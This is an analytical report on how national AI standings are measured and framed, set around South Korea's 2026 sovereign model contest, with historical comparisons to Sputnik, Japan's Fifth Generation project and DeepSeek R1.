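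Percentages of the leader's score have another weakness, because the zero point of the scale is partly arbitrary. The business-project test produces an Elo rating, a number based on comparisons between models' work. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000 to get a score between 0 and 1. A model rated 1,000 gets 0.25, half the score of a model rated 1,500. If the company instead divided the ratings by 2,500 without subtracting anything, the models would get 0.4 and 0.6, and the weaker one would have two-thirds of the stronger one's score. A target of 95 percent of the best systems' performance means little until the ministry specifies a test and a version.

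### France takes third place

Mistral overtook the Korean developers six weeks after the August announcement. On 6 October Artificial Analysis said that Mistral Large 4 had given France the most intelligent model outside the United States and China. The preview version scored 38 on the index that autumn, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*.

Its score then fell to 25 when the company introduced version 5.0, while a later release of Mistral Large 4 reached 26 at its high setting, according to Artificial Analysis. The Korean models scored 8 to 14 points in early December, probably on version 5.0.1. If so, the best of them scored about half as high as Mistral.

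Mistral Large 4's overall score of 26 combines scores of 40.6 in knowledge work, 31.7 in the general category, 18.9 in coding and 13.0 in science (Raschka, 2026). Because these scores are so uneven, its lead over other countries' models could grow or shrink if Artificial Analysis weighted the four categories differently. South Korea might still have a claim to third place based on its number of capable developers, since France's position depends on one company.

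Neither country's rank measures how far it is from second place. On 17 July China's Kimi K3 was within three points of Claude Fable 5, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). South Korea was much further behind China than China was behind the United States. In August even Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, which has 27 billion parameters, scored 52, five points more than Motif 3, which has 314 billion.

OhmyNews reports that only the United States, China and South Korea had models above 40 points at the time. South Korea, which scored 47, would therefore have come third with any score from 41 to 52.

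### Counting notable models

South Korea also came third in the count of notable models in Stanford University's *AI Index 2026*. The Korea Times (2026) gives the totals for 2025 as 50 for the United States, 30 for China and five for South Korea. Stanford counted 95 worldwide, according to Fudan University, so South Korea accounted for about one in nineteen. The country ranked first in AI patents per person, which adjusts for its smaller population.

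Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* reports that Stanford later planned to raise the Korean total to eight. LG AI Research made four of the eight. The list also included Naver's HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think, which the ministry had disqualified over its borrowed encoder. The ministry nevertheless welcomed the longer list as international recognition of Korean models' performance. With eight models, South Korea would still be third, behind China's 30.

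Stanford has drawn on Epoch AI's database for this count in past editions. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* explains that a model is notable if it meets any one of these conditions:

- It has more than 5,000 citations. (A shorter definition on Epoch AI's website says 1,000.)
- Its training cost more than $1 million in 2023 prices or at least 1 percent of the most expensive model's cost, whichever is greater.
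- It has more than a million monthly users.
- It was the best model at a task of genuine interest when it came out, usually on a recognised benchmark.
- It has comparable historical importance, or Epoch AI's staff judge it equally notable.

These conditions suit a database that records the history of AI, but they do not measure how close a developer is to the frontier. A developer can qualify by leading on one specialised benchmark, and two models count equally even if one is far more capable. A new model rarely has thousands of citations, so most recent entries probably qualify through cost, performance or staff judgement.

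In August the ministry pointed out that Epoch AI had listed all four contest models, and that only the United States, China and South Korea had notable models from 2026. But Epoch AI can take months to add less prominent models, so some countries may have been missing because its staff had not yet added their models.

### A ranking that puts the United Arab Emirates first

The market research firm Counterpoint Research put Abu Dhabi's Falcon-H1 first in its sovereign AI index for the first half of 2026, according to *Middle East Leads Sovereign AI LLM Race in H1 2026* (Einstein, 2026). *Falcon H1 tops new global sovereign AI index*, from Middle East AI News, reports that the firm assessed 170 models in more than 80 countries on four measures: government-led ownership, whether the developer built the model from the ground up, depth in the local language, and wide use.

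Falcon-H1 does well on these measures. The Abu Dhabi government owns its developer, which trained the model itself and made an Arabic version. The emirate has also built Falcon-H1 into TAMM, its app for public services. General ability is not one of the four measures, so it doesn't count against Falcon-H1 that its largest version has only 34 billion parameters.

The ownership measure favours the Gulf's way of organising AI development over state support for private companies, even where the government can freely run and modify those companies' models.

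South Korea ranks behind the UAE and Saudi Arabia on this index, but it accounts for 17 percent of the models built from the ground up, the largest share of any country. Counterpoint says that 56 percent of the 170 models are adaptations of existing ones, so about 75 were built from the ground up, and South Korea's share would be about 13. CNAS counted only 21 in all the countries it covers, probably because it leaves out models without public support.

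Counterpoint Research's *Sovereign AI LLM Research Report* (2026) uses the United States and China only as reference points, so coming first means leading the remaining countries. If Artificial Analysis had left out the same two countries in August, South Korea would have been first on its index.

The report is also meant to separate truly sovereign models from those with only a national brand. Yet Einstein (2026), in *NVIDIA Dominates With 92% Share in Counterpoint Research’s Sovereign AI LLM Index*, reports that NVIDIA, an American company, has a 92 percent share, presumably of the chips behind the models.

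### The computing power behind a Korean model

Training compute is another measure of how close a newcomer is to the leaders, based on what went into a model instead of how well it does on tests. SK Telecom published enough detail about A.X K1 for outsiders to estimate its training compute and check the estimate.

A.X K1 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses eight of its 192 sub-networks for each token, plus one that all tokens share, so only about 33 billion of its 519 billion parameters are active at a time. At six operations per active parameter for each of the roughly 10 trillion training tokens, the estimate is

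C ≈ 6 × (33 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Using all 519 billion parameters would give 3.1 × 10²⁵, nearly 16 times as much. The company also lists three training stages of 7 trillion, 1.66 trillion and 0.6 trillion tokens, which total 9.26 trillion and would lower the estimate to 1.8 × 10²⁴.

The hardware provides a separate check. SK Telecom had planned to use 1,024 Nvidia H200 GPUs for about 75 days, each performing 384 trillion operations a second, for a total of 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In early tests, each GPU reached only 95 trillion because the machines spent too much time exchanging data. The engineers raised the speed to 302 trillion, mostly by spreading the model's sub-networks over eight GPUs instead of 32 and changing how they divided its layers between machines. Several days into the run, they increased the number of GPUs to 1,536.

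If all 1,536 GPUs had worked at the best measured speed throughout the 73-day run, they would have performed

1,536 × 73 × 86,400 × (3.02 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is an upper estimate, because SK Telecom began with fewer GPUs and probably lost time to interruptions and slower stages. The six-operations rule omits some of the computation, such as comparing tokens with each other in long documents. The two methods give estimates that differ by less than half, which is close enough for a comparison with much larger models.

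A.X K1 used about a tenth of the training compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and about 1/250 of its estimate for Grok 4, from the American company xAI. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* identifies GPT-4 as the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which is about five times what A.X K1 used, and counted more than 30 such models by June 2025. A.X K1 also used less than a third of the training compute of Switzerland's Apertus, although it has more than seven times as many parameters.

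A 250-fold difference in compute does not mean a 250-fold difference in ability, because better methods and data let a developer achieve more with the same number of operations. SK Telecom also used other developers' open models to write some of its training material, so A.X K1 benefited from computing that the estimate leaves out. On the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, SK Telecom reports 89.8 for A.X K1 against 88.4 for DeepSeek-V3.1. But on a test of reasoning over long documents, A.X K1 scored 36.0 against 53.3. SK Telecom attributes the model's shortfalls in long documents and complex coding mainly to its smaller training run.

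### Why the rankings differ

A ranking by best model counts only one result per country, so a single release can immediately reorder it, as Mistral's did, and a country's other developers don't affect its position. In a count of notable models, LG's four entries count four times as much as a single better model, and a country can rise by publishing more often without improving its best model.

Shares of computing power usually change more slowly, because countries have to buy chips and build data centres. These shares also include chips that never train a national model. Only a tenth to a fifth of the world's computing power is outside the United States and China, and the country in third place has only part of that. CNAS's investment totals include planned investment, so a government may also rank highly for spending before its investment has produced much.

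How widely people use AI is another separate measure, because using it doesn't require a domestic developer. A hospital can use an American model over the internet or run a Chinese one on its own computers. A country could lead the world in using AI without having a notable model of its own, or build the third-best model while its own companies prefer a foreign one.

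## How a newcomer's success becomes a "Sputnik moment"

A single well-publicised AI release can alarm people outside the industry in a way that a two-point gain on a benchmark index rarely does. Commentators then often compare the release with Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. In a "Sputnik moment", people in the leading country take a rival's visible achievement as proof that they are falling behind and as a reason for urgent national effort.

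In a "Sputnik moment", a rival's achievement surprises the public and gives people without technical knowledge a symbol they can grasp, such as a satellite overhead or an app at the top of the download chart. Commentators infer from the symbol that the rival is strong in general, and they demand a response on that scale. This inference is the weak point, because an achievement is good evidence of general strength only if a weaker rival could not have managed it.

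### Sputnik and the missile gap

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on a version of a missile designed to carry nuclear warheads to another continent. The launch proved that the country had a working long-range rocket, but it gave almost no information about how many it had, because a country with four such missiles could have launched a satellite as easily as one with four hundred.

Many American officials nevertheless came to believe in a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour. The Gaither Committee, which advised President Eisenhower, and the US Air Force both produced exaggerated estimates, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap from 1958. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) reports that in 1961 American intelligence counted four Soviet intercontinental missiles, all at one site, against about forty American ones. The Army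 and the Navy had disputed the higher estimates to little effect, and the government kept the true count secret for years.

According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the American build-up helped bring about sooner a world in which a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. But both countries were developing these missiles before the alarm, so the false estimates probably affected the speed and size of the build-up more than whether it happened.

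The alarm also led to new institutions and laws that had little to do with the number of missiles. In February 1958 the Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) to fund new technology. Later that year Congress created NASA and passed the National Defense Education Act, which put federal money into schools and universities. ARPA later funded much of the early American research on AI, and 25 years after its founding it ran one of the main US programs responding to Japan.

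### Japan's plan for a fifth generation of computers

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) announced its Fifth Generation Computer Systems project at a conference in Tokyo in October 1981. Engineers usually divided earlier computers into four generations, by whether they ran on vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits or microprocessors. MITI wanted the fifth to use many processors at once and to reason with knowledge as well as calculate.

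The project relied on logic programming, a method developed in France and Britain. The programmer supplies facts and rules rather than every step of a calculation, and the computer answers a question by trying to prove a statement from those facts and rules. Given the facts that Aiko is Ben's parent and Ben is Chika's parent, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can prove that Aiko is Chika's grandparent. A useful program might need millions of such steps. The planners hoped to divide them among many processors and reach between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second, when a typical workstation managed about 100,000.

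ICOT, a new institute in Tokyo, started the work in 1982 under a ten-year, three-phase plan. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the total investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. The sum was modest for the industry, since IBM reportedly spent about $1.5 billion on research and development in 1982 alone.

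Japan's aims were mixed. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, maintain that the project was never meant to make Japanese industry more competitive, and that its main purpose was basic research for the benefit of the international community. But Creative Computing (1984) quotes a Japanese explanation of the project that says it would also bring the country "bargaining power". Governments seldom spend hundreds of millions of dollars purely for the world's benefit, but wanting bargaining power is very different from planning to dominate computing.

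### How the plan became a threat

Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University did the most to make Americans see the Japanese project as a "Sputnik moment". He was a leading developer of expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists in fields such as chemistry or medicine. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) describes how the Japanese planners consulted him and invited him to give a keynote speech in Tokyo, where he praised the project and called for more international collaboration. When he returned, he toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about it.

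In 1983 he and the science writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*. They argued that knowledge would replace material resources as the main source of national wealth, and that Japan, with few natural resources, had to build a knowledge industry. They therefore saw its national AI programme as a bid to become the world's dominant industrial power, and warned that failure to answer it would reduce the United States to "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". They wanted a concentrated American project in reply, which they compared to the space shuttle programme.

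The book promoted the idea well beyond computer science. *Computers that think in Japanese?*, Birss's newspaper review of the 1984 edition, called it "a call to arms", and the British electronics entrepreneur Clive Sinclair endorsed it as essential reading.

Garvey thinks Feigenbaum used the Japanese project to win back money for American AI. ARPA had cut its support in the early 1970s, after researchers failed to build the machines they had promised, and a foreign threat could persuade funders who no longer believed such promises. Feigenbaum stood to benefit, but he could still have been sincere, since someone could admire the project in Tokyo and also worry about it at home.

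His inference was weaker than the one from Sputnik, because launching a satellite required a working rocket, while Japan had only announced a ten-year plan. Two prominent AI researchers made versions of this objection at the time. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, pointed out that leading Americans had claimed in 1958 that they were close to almost the same goals.

The other was John McCarthy, who created the AI programming language Lisp. In his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck*, McCarthy (1983) complained of "apocalyptic language" that implied only one country's computer industry could survive. He had visited ICOT and found about 40 engineers and scientists, all under 35 and on three-year loans from Japanese companies. When he asked who was working on giving computers common sense, he was told that no one was.

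McCarthy had little doubt that the project would succeed in building parallel machines for logic programming, which was straightforward engineering. But giving machines common sense required scientific discoveries, which nobody could schedule. For the same reason, he opposed an American programme modelled on the Apollo moon landings. Apollo's managers knew from the start roughly how to reach the moon, so they could cut whatever did not serve their plan. Nobody knew which research would lead to intelligent machines, so he preferred to let researchers propose their own goals and compete for grants.

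### The programmes that answered Japan

Governments and companies launched several large programmes within about three years of the Tokyo conference. Garvey gives the budgets:

| Programme | Who ran it | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) | 13 American corporations | Paid by its members |
| Strategic Computing Initiative | DARPA | $1 billion over ten years |
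| ESPRIT | European Community | $1.5 billion over five years |
| Alvey | British government | $500 million |

Even without MCC, these add up to $3 billion, about seven times what Ishikawa says Japan invested. Garvey reports that the size of the American initiative inspired the larger European one, and in *“AI for Social Good” and the First AI Arms Race* (Garvey, 2020) he describes the whole episode as an arms race that ran for over a decade.

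Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book cannot explain all of this. The computer scientist Philip Treleaven attributes the European programmes to the 1981 conference, two years before the book. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, he recalls that government delegations came home concluding that Japan had a fundamentally better way to organise industrial research and might come to lead the world in computer products. Japan had even invited Britain to join the project, to which Britain later responded with Alvey.

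The programmes also had goals that were not in the Japanese plan. The Strategic Computing Initiative aimed to develop military systems, including tanks that could navigate by themselves. Japan's plan gave officials who already wanted such systems a convenient reason to fund them.

### What Japan built

McCarthy was right on both counts. ICOT built several working parallel machines and a programming language, KL1, to run on them. *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (Feigenbaum and Shrobe, 1993) evaluated the results a decade after the alarm. By Feigenbaum's account, the hardware and software together reached 150 million logical inferences per second, within the planned range and about 1,500 times the speed of an early-1980s workstation. But the applications never got beyond demonstrations. Japanese computer makers lost interest because customers had little use for the applications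 and the project relied on a language outside the mainstream.

Meanwhile, ordinary computers became fast enough to make special machines unnecessary. In June 1992, the New York Times reported that Japan's bold effort to seize the lead in computing had missed many of its goals, and that the government was offering the software free to anyone, even foreigners. Watkins reprints the story in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who led the project, said that critics who once called it reckless now faulted it for not achieving such grand goals.

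That verdict was partly unfair, because Japan's supposed aim of seizing the lead came largely from alarmed foreigners. But the project also fell short of its own plan to change what people used computers for. One outside assessment, *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, blames the planning. ICOT fixed the phases, milestones and hardware in advance, as a company might when developing a product, but ten years of basic research can't follow such a schedule.

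The benefits were mostly in people and methods. Engineers took research experience back to their companies after three years at ICOT, and Japanese researchers became better connected abroad. Odagiri (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, considers temporary secondment effective in a labour market where researchers seldom changed employers. He also credits the project with spreading knowledge beyond its members, but doubts that later projects should copy it.

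### DeepSeek's R1

By 2018, Garvey saw a new AI arms race forming between the United States and China, and thought this threat might have more substance than the Japanese one. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, gave that race its symbol when it released R1 on 20 January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify the weights.

R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its working at length before it answers. DeepSeek built it on V3, a mixture-of-experts model released in December. In the main stage of further training, the model attempted mathematics and programming problems, a program checked the answers, and the training reinforced the working that led to correct ones. OpenAI had introduced a reasoning model some months earlier, but it did not release the weights and hid the full working from users. DeepSeek released R1's weights, showed users its full working, and offered a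 free app.

The app did more than the technical papers to cause the surprise. Over the following weekend it became the most downloaded free app on Apple's American store, according to the BBC's *China's DeepSeek AI shakes industry and dents America's swagger*. On Monday 27 January, a week after the release, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent. MoneyWeek's *China's DeepSeek AI is a 'Sputnik moment' for the US* gives the loss as $593 billion, the largest one-day fall in a company's value in Wall Street's history. The shares rose almost 9 percent the next day, recovering about two-fifths of the loss.

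### What the $5.6 million paid for

Much of the shock came from a reported training cost of $5.6 million. In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million GPU hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. The figure covers V3's final training run, including a short post-training stage. The report expressly excludes earlier research and experiments with designs, methods and data. The figure also doesn't cover salaries or the purchase of chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 GPUs, which would have cost about $51 million at an illustrative $25,000 each.

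The $5.6 million also excludes the further training that turned V3 into R1, but this adds little, since DeepSeek later put the computing cost of that stage at about $294,000. A larger omission is the earlier research that the company needed to make the final run succeed. Investors who compared $5.6 million with an American laboratory's whole budget were therefore comparing the cost of one training run with all of a company's spending.

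The number itself was plausible. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual rule gives

C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is about half the training compute of Switzerland's Apertus, which a public consortium could afford. DeepSeek stood out for how capable a model it got from that much compute. Ten days after the market fall, even Marc Andreessen's own venture capital firm called the cost "alleged" in *DeepSeek* (Sinofsky and Casado, 2025), a discussion of the release.

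### Who called it a Sputnik moment

Andreessen, whose firm invests in technology start-ups, had made the comparison famous. Hetzner (2025) reports in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’* that he likened R1 to the first satellite. He posted the phrase on X on the Sunday before the market fell. The Daily Beast describes him as an adviser to Donald Trump, who had returned to office on the day of R1's release.

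The investors who sold Nvidia's shares feared that American companies would spend less, whereas a Sputnik moment calls for the leading country to spend more. If a good model needed fewer and weaker chips, Nvidia might sell fewer of them. Kathleen Brooks, research director at the broker XTB, connected the two worries in a note to clients quoted by Fortune (2025). She wrote that if China was quickly catching up in the "AI race", this would upend the economics of AI.

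A low training cost alone does not support that conclusion. Cheaper models can lead people to use AI more, and developers can spend the savings on larger models. On the day of the fall, Kahn (2025) argued in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout* that DeepSeek might be less dangerous to Nvidia and to American export controls than many assumed. Nvidia's later position supports his view of the risk to the company. South Korea alone planned in 2026 to buy 10,000 of Nvidia's newest GPUs for a single programme.

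R1 was ambiguous evidence about export controls. The United States had restricted sales of its best chips to China since 2022, yet DeepSeek came close to the leading American models, which suggests that the controls had failed. But it did so partly by learning to use weaker chips more efficiently, so the controls did constrain it. A company with DeepSeek's methods and far more computing power would presumably have built a better model.

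### A private company as a national symbol

Sputnik and the Fifth Generation project were both state programmes, but DeepSeek was not a state-backed entrant by the definition used for other countries' projects. It grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that paid for its chips and staff. In January 2025 it had no known state owner and had not won a public contest like the one South Korea would soon hold.

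This makes R1 weaker evidence of the strength of Chinese industrial policy, though not of Chinese engineering. DeepSeek benefited from China's universities and large supply of trained engineers, much as American start-ups benefit from theirs. But as far as outsiders could tell, its success owed little to being chosen by a ministry. A government that wanted to copy that success would have needed to explain how it would find the next DeepSeek before anyone had heard of it. In South Korea's contest, the ministry later eliminated Motif, a small start-up that had the best benchmark score.

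State interest in such companies can also come after they succeed, so one that started without state backing can still become a national asset. The export controls China drafted in October 2026, for example, would give Beijing a say over which of the largest models leave the country, including those from private developers.

### How close China was in 2026

Chinese developers stayed close to the frontier after R1, which suggests that its success was not a lucky exception. Kimi K3 nearly matched Claude Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026, and the best open models, a category in which Chinese developers are prominent, trailed the best closed ones by only a few months.

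The size of the gap depends on the test. The September revisions of the index cut DeepSeek's V4 Pro from 84 to 71 percent of Claude Opus 5's score. This may be because Chinese developers tune their models more closely to known tests, or because the new tests stressed different skills.

The gap in computing power was much wider, with the United States hosting about seven times as much as China. People alarmed by R1 were right that Chinese laboratories could build models near the frontier and keep doing so, but some wrongly took this as proof that the United States had lost its lead, or that its lead in chips no longer mattered.

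### How the alarms differed, and what they left behind

R1 was better evidence than either of the earlier symbols because a weak AI industry could not have produced it, and anyone with enough hardware could test the published weights. In 2022 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, citing the engineer Missy Cummings, warned that countries could fake AI advances fairly easily and so tempt rivals into chasing abilities that nobody had. Open weights largely prevent countries from faking a model's abilities, but outsiders still have to estimate its cost, so claims about cost could still mislead.

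In each case, people mistakenly drew a broad conclusion from a narrow fact. Sputnik showed how good one Soviet rocket was, and Americans drew conclusions about the number of Soviet missiles. The Fifth Generation plan showed what Japan hoped to do, and foreigners treated it as a forecast. R1 showed that a skilled team could do a lot with modest computing power, and some investors concluded that computing power would lose its value. It would have been better to ask what else had to be true for the alarm to be justified, for example that the Soviets had hundreds of missiles, that Japan had a team working on common sense, or that chip orders were falling. Officials with the right information could have checked the number of missiles in the late 1950s, and McCarthy checked whether Japan had such a team by asking.

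Some of the resulting policies lasted longer than the mistaken beliefs behind them. NASA and DARPA still exist, and DARPA's budget for 2026 is about $4.3 billion. The Strategic Computing Initiative ended in 1993 and MCC stopped work in 2000, but joint research by companies and universities became the standard way to organise public funding in Europe. Treleaven found that University College London, where he worked, had closer ties with Philips, Siemens and Thomson than with any British company. European governments had overestimated Japan's chances of leading the industry, but they were right that their own companies and universities had little contact with each other.

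Garvey finds that American computer scientists called Japan's Fifth Generation project a failure while judging their own side's programmes, launched in response, less strictly. He quotes one participant who already called the Strategic Computing Initiative a success because "we've got the money."

R1's effects on policy are harder to separate from existing plans. American chip controls were already more than two years old. Trump had promoted the Stargate data-centre project six days before the market fell, so it cannot have been a response to the fall. The clearest change was in attitudes to open weights. In July 2025 the White House called for leading American open models in its AI Action Plan, and a year later Nvidia and its allies made the same case in their letter. That same month, however, the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models. South Korea began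 its own contest five months after R1 and required the winners to publish their work, but it also had domestic reasons, and the timing alone does not show that DeepSeek was the cause.

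## How the newcomers are described, and by whom

Politicians and journalists apply several ready-made descriptions to new national models, including "Sputnik moment". Sociologists call such descriptions frames. A frame singles out a problem, a cause and a remedy, so two people can report the same facts accurately and still steer their audiences towards opposite policies. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) treats frames as shared ways of interpreting events and calls a dispute between people who favour different frames a framing contest.

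State-backed entrants have attracted at least six frames since 2023:

| Frame | Problem | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third power after the United States and China | The country ranks too low, or could slip | Too little investment | Spend until the rank is secure |
| Independent alternative to both | Everyone relies on two countries | Either one can cut off access | Use models from elsewhere |
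| Maker, not taker | Profits and decisions go abroad | The country buys what it could build | Fund domestic developers |
| Ally or market | A partner may turn to the other side | The rival offers it chips and models | Make it a better offer |
| Wasteful latecomer | Public money buys a weak model | The leaders spend far more | Buy or adapt a model instead |
| New contestant in an arms race | A rival may win | The rival is moving faster | Speed up |

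A single speech can combine several of these.

### Rank and independence

South Korean officials and newspapers favour describing the country as the "third power" in AI. In his budget speech of 4 November 2025, President Lee Jae-myung asked parliament for 10.1 trillion won (about $7 billion) to make South Korea one of "the world's top three AI powers", according to eNCA's *South Korea to triple AI spending, boost defence budget*. In August 2026 Yonhap's *LG·SKT·업스테이지 독파모 3파전…한국 AI 글로벌 3위* reported that the country had consolidated that position and overtaken the main European and Canadian models.

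The phrase draws attention to the countries that South Korea has passed and away from the distance to second place. Two months earlier, the Taiwanese report *美中稱霸全球AI市場 韓國K-AI四大企業競逐核心模型* (吳, 2026) had described the country as still chasing. It put private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States, $12.4 billion in China and about $1 billion in South Korea. These figures exaggerate the distance because they leave out government money. They also show 23 times as much private investment in the United States as in China, although China's best models are close to the American ones.

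Writers can also choose between Stanford's two counts of notable Korean models. The Taiwanese report used the higher one, while EconoTimes' *South Korea Targets Top-Three AI Status as Model Output Trails Rivals* still used the lower one in November 2026.

A claim to third place is easy to refute if whoever makes it names a measure in advance. France took third place on the Artificial Analysis index within two months of South Korea's announcement. Officials who name no measure can switch to one on which their country does well.

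The "alternative" frame appeals to buyers in other countries who don't want to depend on Washington or Beijing. When Ryu Je-myung, the vice science minister, announced the contest results in August, he argued that a strong Korean model had become more urgent for national security and economic sovereignty because countries were starting to put export controls on AI. OhmyNews also reports that Hugging Face had proposed jointly promoting South Korea as an "alternative country". That account apparently comes from the Korean side.

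People who offer an alternative to American models rarely mention American chips. The Dutch member of the European Parliament Bart Groothuis was blunter in November 2026. He said of Nvidia, "We have no alternative," and called its position a bizarre monopoly, according to Știrile ProTV's *Europa nu are alternative la Nvidia*, a Romanian report based on one by Politico. A Korean or French model can still protect a buyer from losing access to Claude or Qwen, but not from a cut in the supply of new chips.

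A model is a real alternative if people outside its home country choose it. National projects most often build on models from four developers, and only one of these, Mistral, is neither American nor Chinese. If that is still true after several more years of Korean releases, the word "alternative" will have described what the newcomers hoped to become.

### Makers, allies and customers

The British government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, written by the technology investor Matt Clifford, said that Britain should be an AI maker, not an AI taker. Other governments express the same idea differently. Egypt's draft policy aims to create more than 250 local AI companies and move away from imported AI, and Nigeria's strategy promises less dependence on foreign systems. ICTworks' *Sovereign AI is a Nvidia sales channel using development language*, a blog post on technology in poorer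 countries, collects these examples. It adds that Nigeria lists Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon among the organisations that helped formulate its strategy.

This frame draws attention to who earns the profits, pays taxes and acquires skills. It also makes buying sound passive, although a hospital that uses a foreign model well may gain more than a developer whose model nobody wants. Daeil Chun of the market research firm IDC Korea told Fierce Network, an American trade publication, in 2025 that South Korea's focus on native models could slow its adoption of AI by putting less emphasis on applications. The division into makers and takers would be misleading if countries that mostly buy AI gained as much in productivity, and kept as much bargaining power, as countries that build it. Few of these projects are old enough to show whether that is the case.

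Foreign-policy specialists tend to describe newcomers as allies. Chanlett-Avery and Lee, writing for the Asia Society, an American organisation, put South Korea among the leading AI countries and see "ripe opportunities for expanded alliance and regional cooperation". Companies see the newcomers as customers. Basu (2026) reports in *"I am giving you money!" Nvidia's CEO wants every country to build its own AI* that Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants a new class of buyers that includes entire countries.

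Unlike national rankings, both descriptions show that the United States and China have a stake in what a smaller country uses. But they present that country mainly as something for others to win. Thailand and the United Arab Emirates, both close American partners, have built national models on Alibaba's Qwen, so a government's alliances are a poor guide to its developers' choices. If such choices became common, the idea that a country joins one side's AI system or the other's would be mostly wrong.

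### Waste and the arms race

Those who call the spending wasteful are mostly development specialists, opposition politicians and some experts in the countries that pay. An ICTworks post cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the largest American cloud companies will invest $1.15 trillion from 2025 to 2027, and puts India's AI mission at $1.25 billion. The first figure is 920 times the second, close to the "thousand-to-one head start" that the post says the favourites have.

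The comparison is fair for a government that wants to match the leaders, but it overstates the cost of building something smaller. The cloud companies spend most of that money on data centres that also serve customers, while the computing for Motif 3 would have cost about $15 million. Whether the spending is wasteful depends on how widely the model is used at a reasonable price, regardless of its ranking.

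People who agree that a country is behind in AI can still disagree about the remedy. In October 2026, ABC News' *Nvidia CEO encourages Europe's lagging AI sector* reported that Huang had urged Europe's industry to get going and promoted a modular system for building data centres quickly. ICTworks describes a similar lag but recommends small models that run on local devices.

In 2025, Fierce Network described AI development as a contest, writing that South Korea and Saudi Arabia "have entered the ring" and that the global AI race was no longer limited to two countries. Kerry Mackereth's 2021 essay for the AI Now Institute, a New York research organisation, examines the arms-race version of this idea, in which AI is a zero-sum game and the winner dominates every other country economically, politically and militarily. She takes much of her evidence from official American reports about China,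 written before the newcomers had large models.

President Lee gave the most urgent version in his budget speech, telling parliament that a country even one day late in AI would fall "behind by an entire generation", according to Bloomberg's *South Korea's Lee puts AI centre stage in first budget speech*. MLex's *South Korea's Lee calls for swift passing of 'budget bill'* (2025) reports that he was urging parliament to approve his bill as proposed.

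Lee's line is false if taken literally. Motif had the strongest Korean model when it was only eighteen months old, ahead of companies that had worked on language models for years. Lee was presumably exaggerating to make a point about speed, and a long delay can certainly do harm. But Motif's success in his own country is evidence that late starters can still do well, which counts against the race framing.

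The race framing also obscures the ties between supposed opponents. The Fierce Network article that presents Saudi Arabia as a competitor also lists Nvidia, Amazon's cloud business, Cisco and Qualcomm, all American, among the partners of the Saudi state company Humain.

Sometimes "racing" means only hurrying. In July 2026 the South China Morning Post published Park (2026), *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model for cybersecurity*. According to the line under the headline, fears over access to foreign models had accelerated the country's plans. A government that fears losing access to a supplier can hurry to replace it without trying to beat anyone.

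### The same models at home and abroad

Coverage of the South Korean science ministry's briefing on 18 August 2026 varied by outlet. The ministry announced which teams would stay in its contest and presented their models' scores. Yonhap's headline put Korean AI third in the world. The Taiwanese newspaper UDN said in its headline, *韓國自主AI模型3團隊晉級 拚美中以外替代選項*, that the country was striving to become an alternative to the United States and China. The Korea Times ran *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI model project* (Lee, 2026) and stressed in the subheading that Motif had been eliminated despite strong benchmark results.

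All three had support in what the ministry said. But Yonhap treated the country's rank as already achieved, while Taiwan's UDN described it as a goal. Ryu's own words were closer to UDN's version. He said that South Korea was gradually growing into an alternative and moving towards that goal step by step.

Reports can also describe the same company's models differently. In August, Yonhap presented SK Telecom's A.X K2 as world-class at mathematics, citing a gold-medal-standard score on problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad and a joint world-best 97.1 percent on a test based on an American competition. In June, before these results, 吳 had presented the A.X series in Taiwan as "sovereign AI" whose main strength was its understanding of Korea's language, industry and culture. Both descriptions can be accurate, but they would give Korean readers the impression of a model that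 competes with the world's best and Taiwanese readers the impression of one suited to Korean customers.

These examples show that the frames exist, but finding out how common each one is takes a systematic count. Anthis and colleagues used software to sort millions of newspaper articles and social media posts about AI from 2018 to 2024 into topics, based on which words tend to appear together. They then read the most typical texts and interviewed 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They found three main debates: how developers make AI, whether it is a tool or something like a mind, and how people should use it, including whether to slow its development or speed it up.

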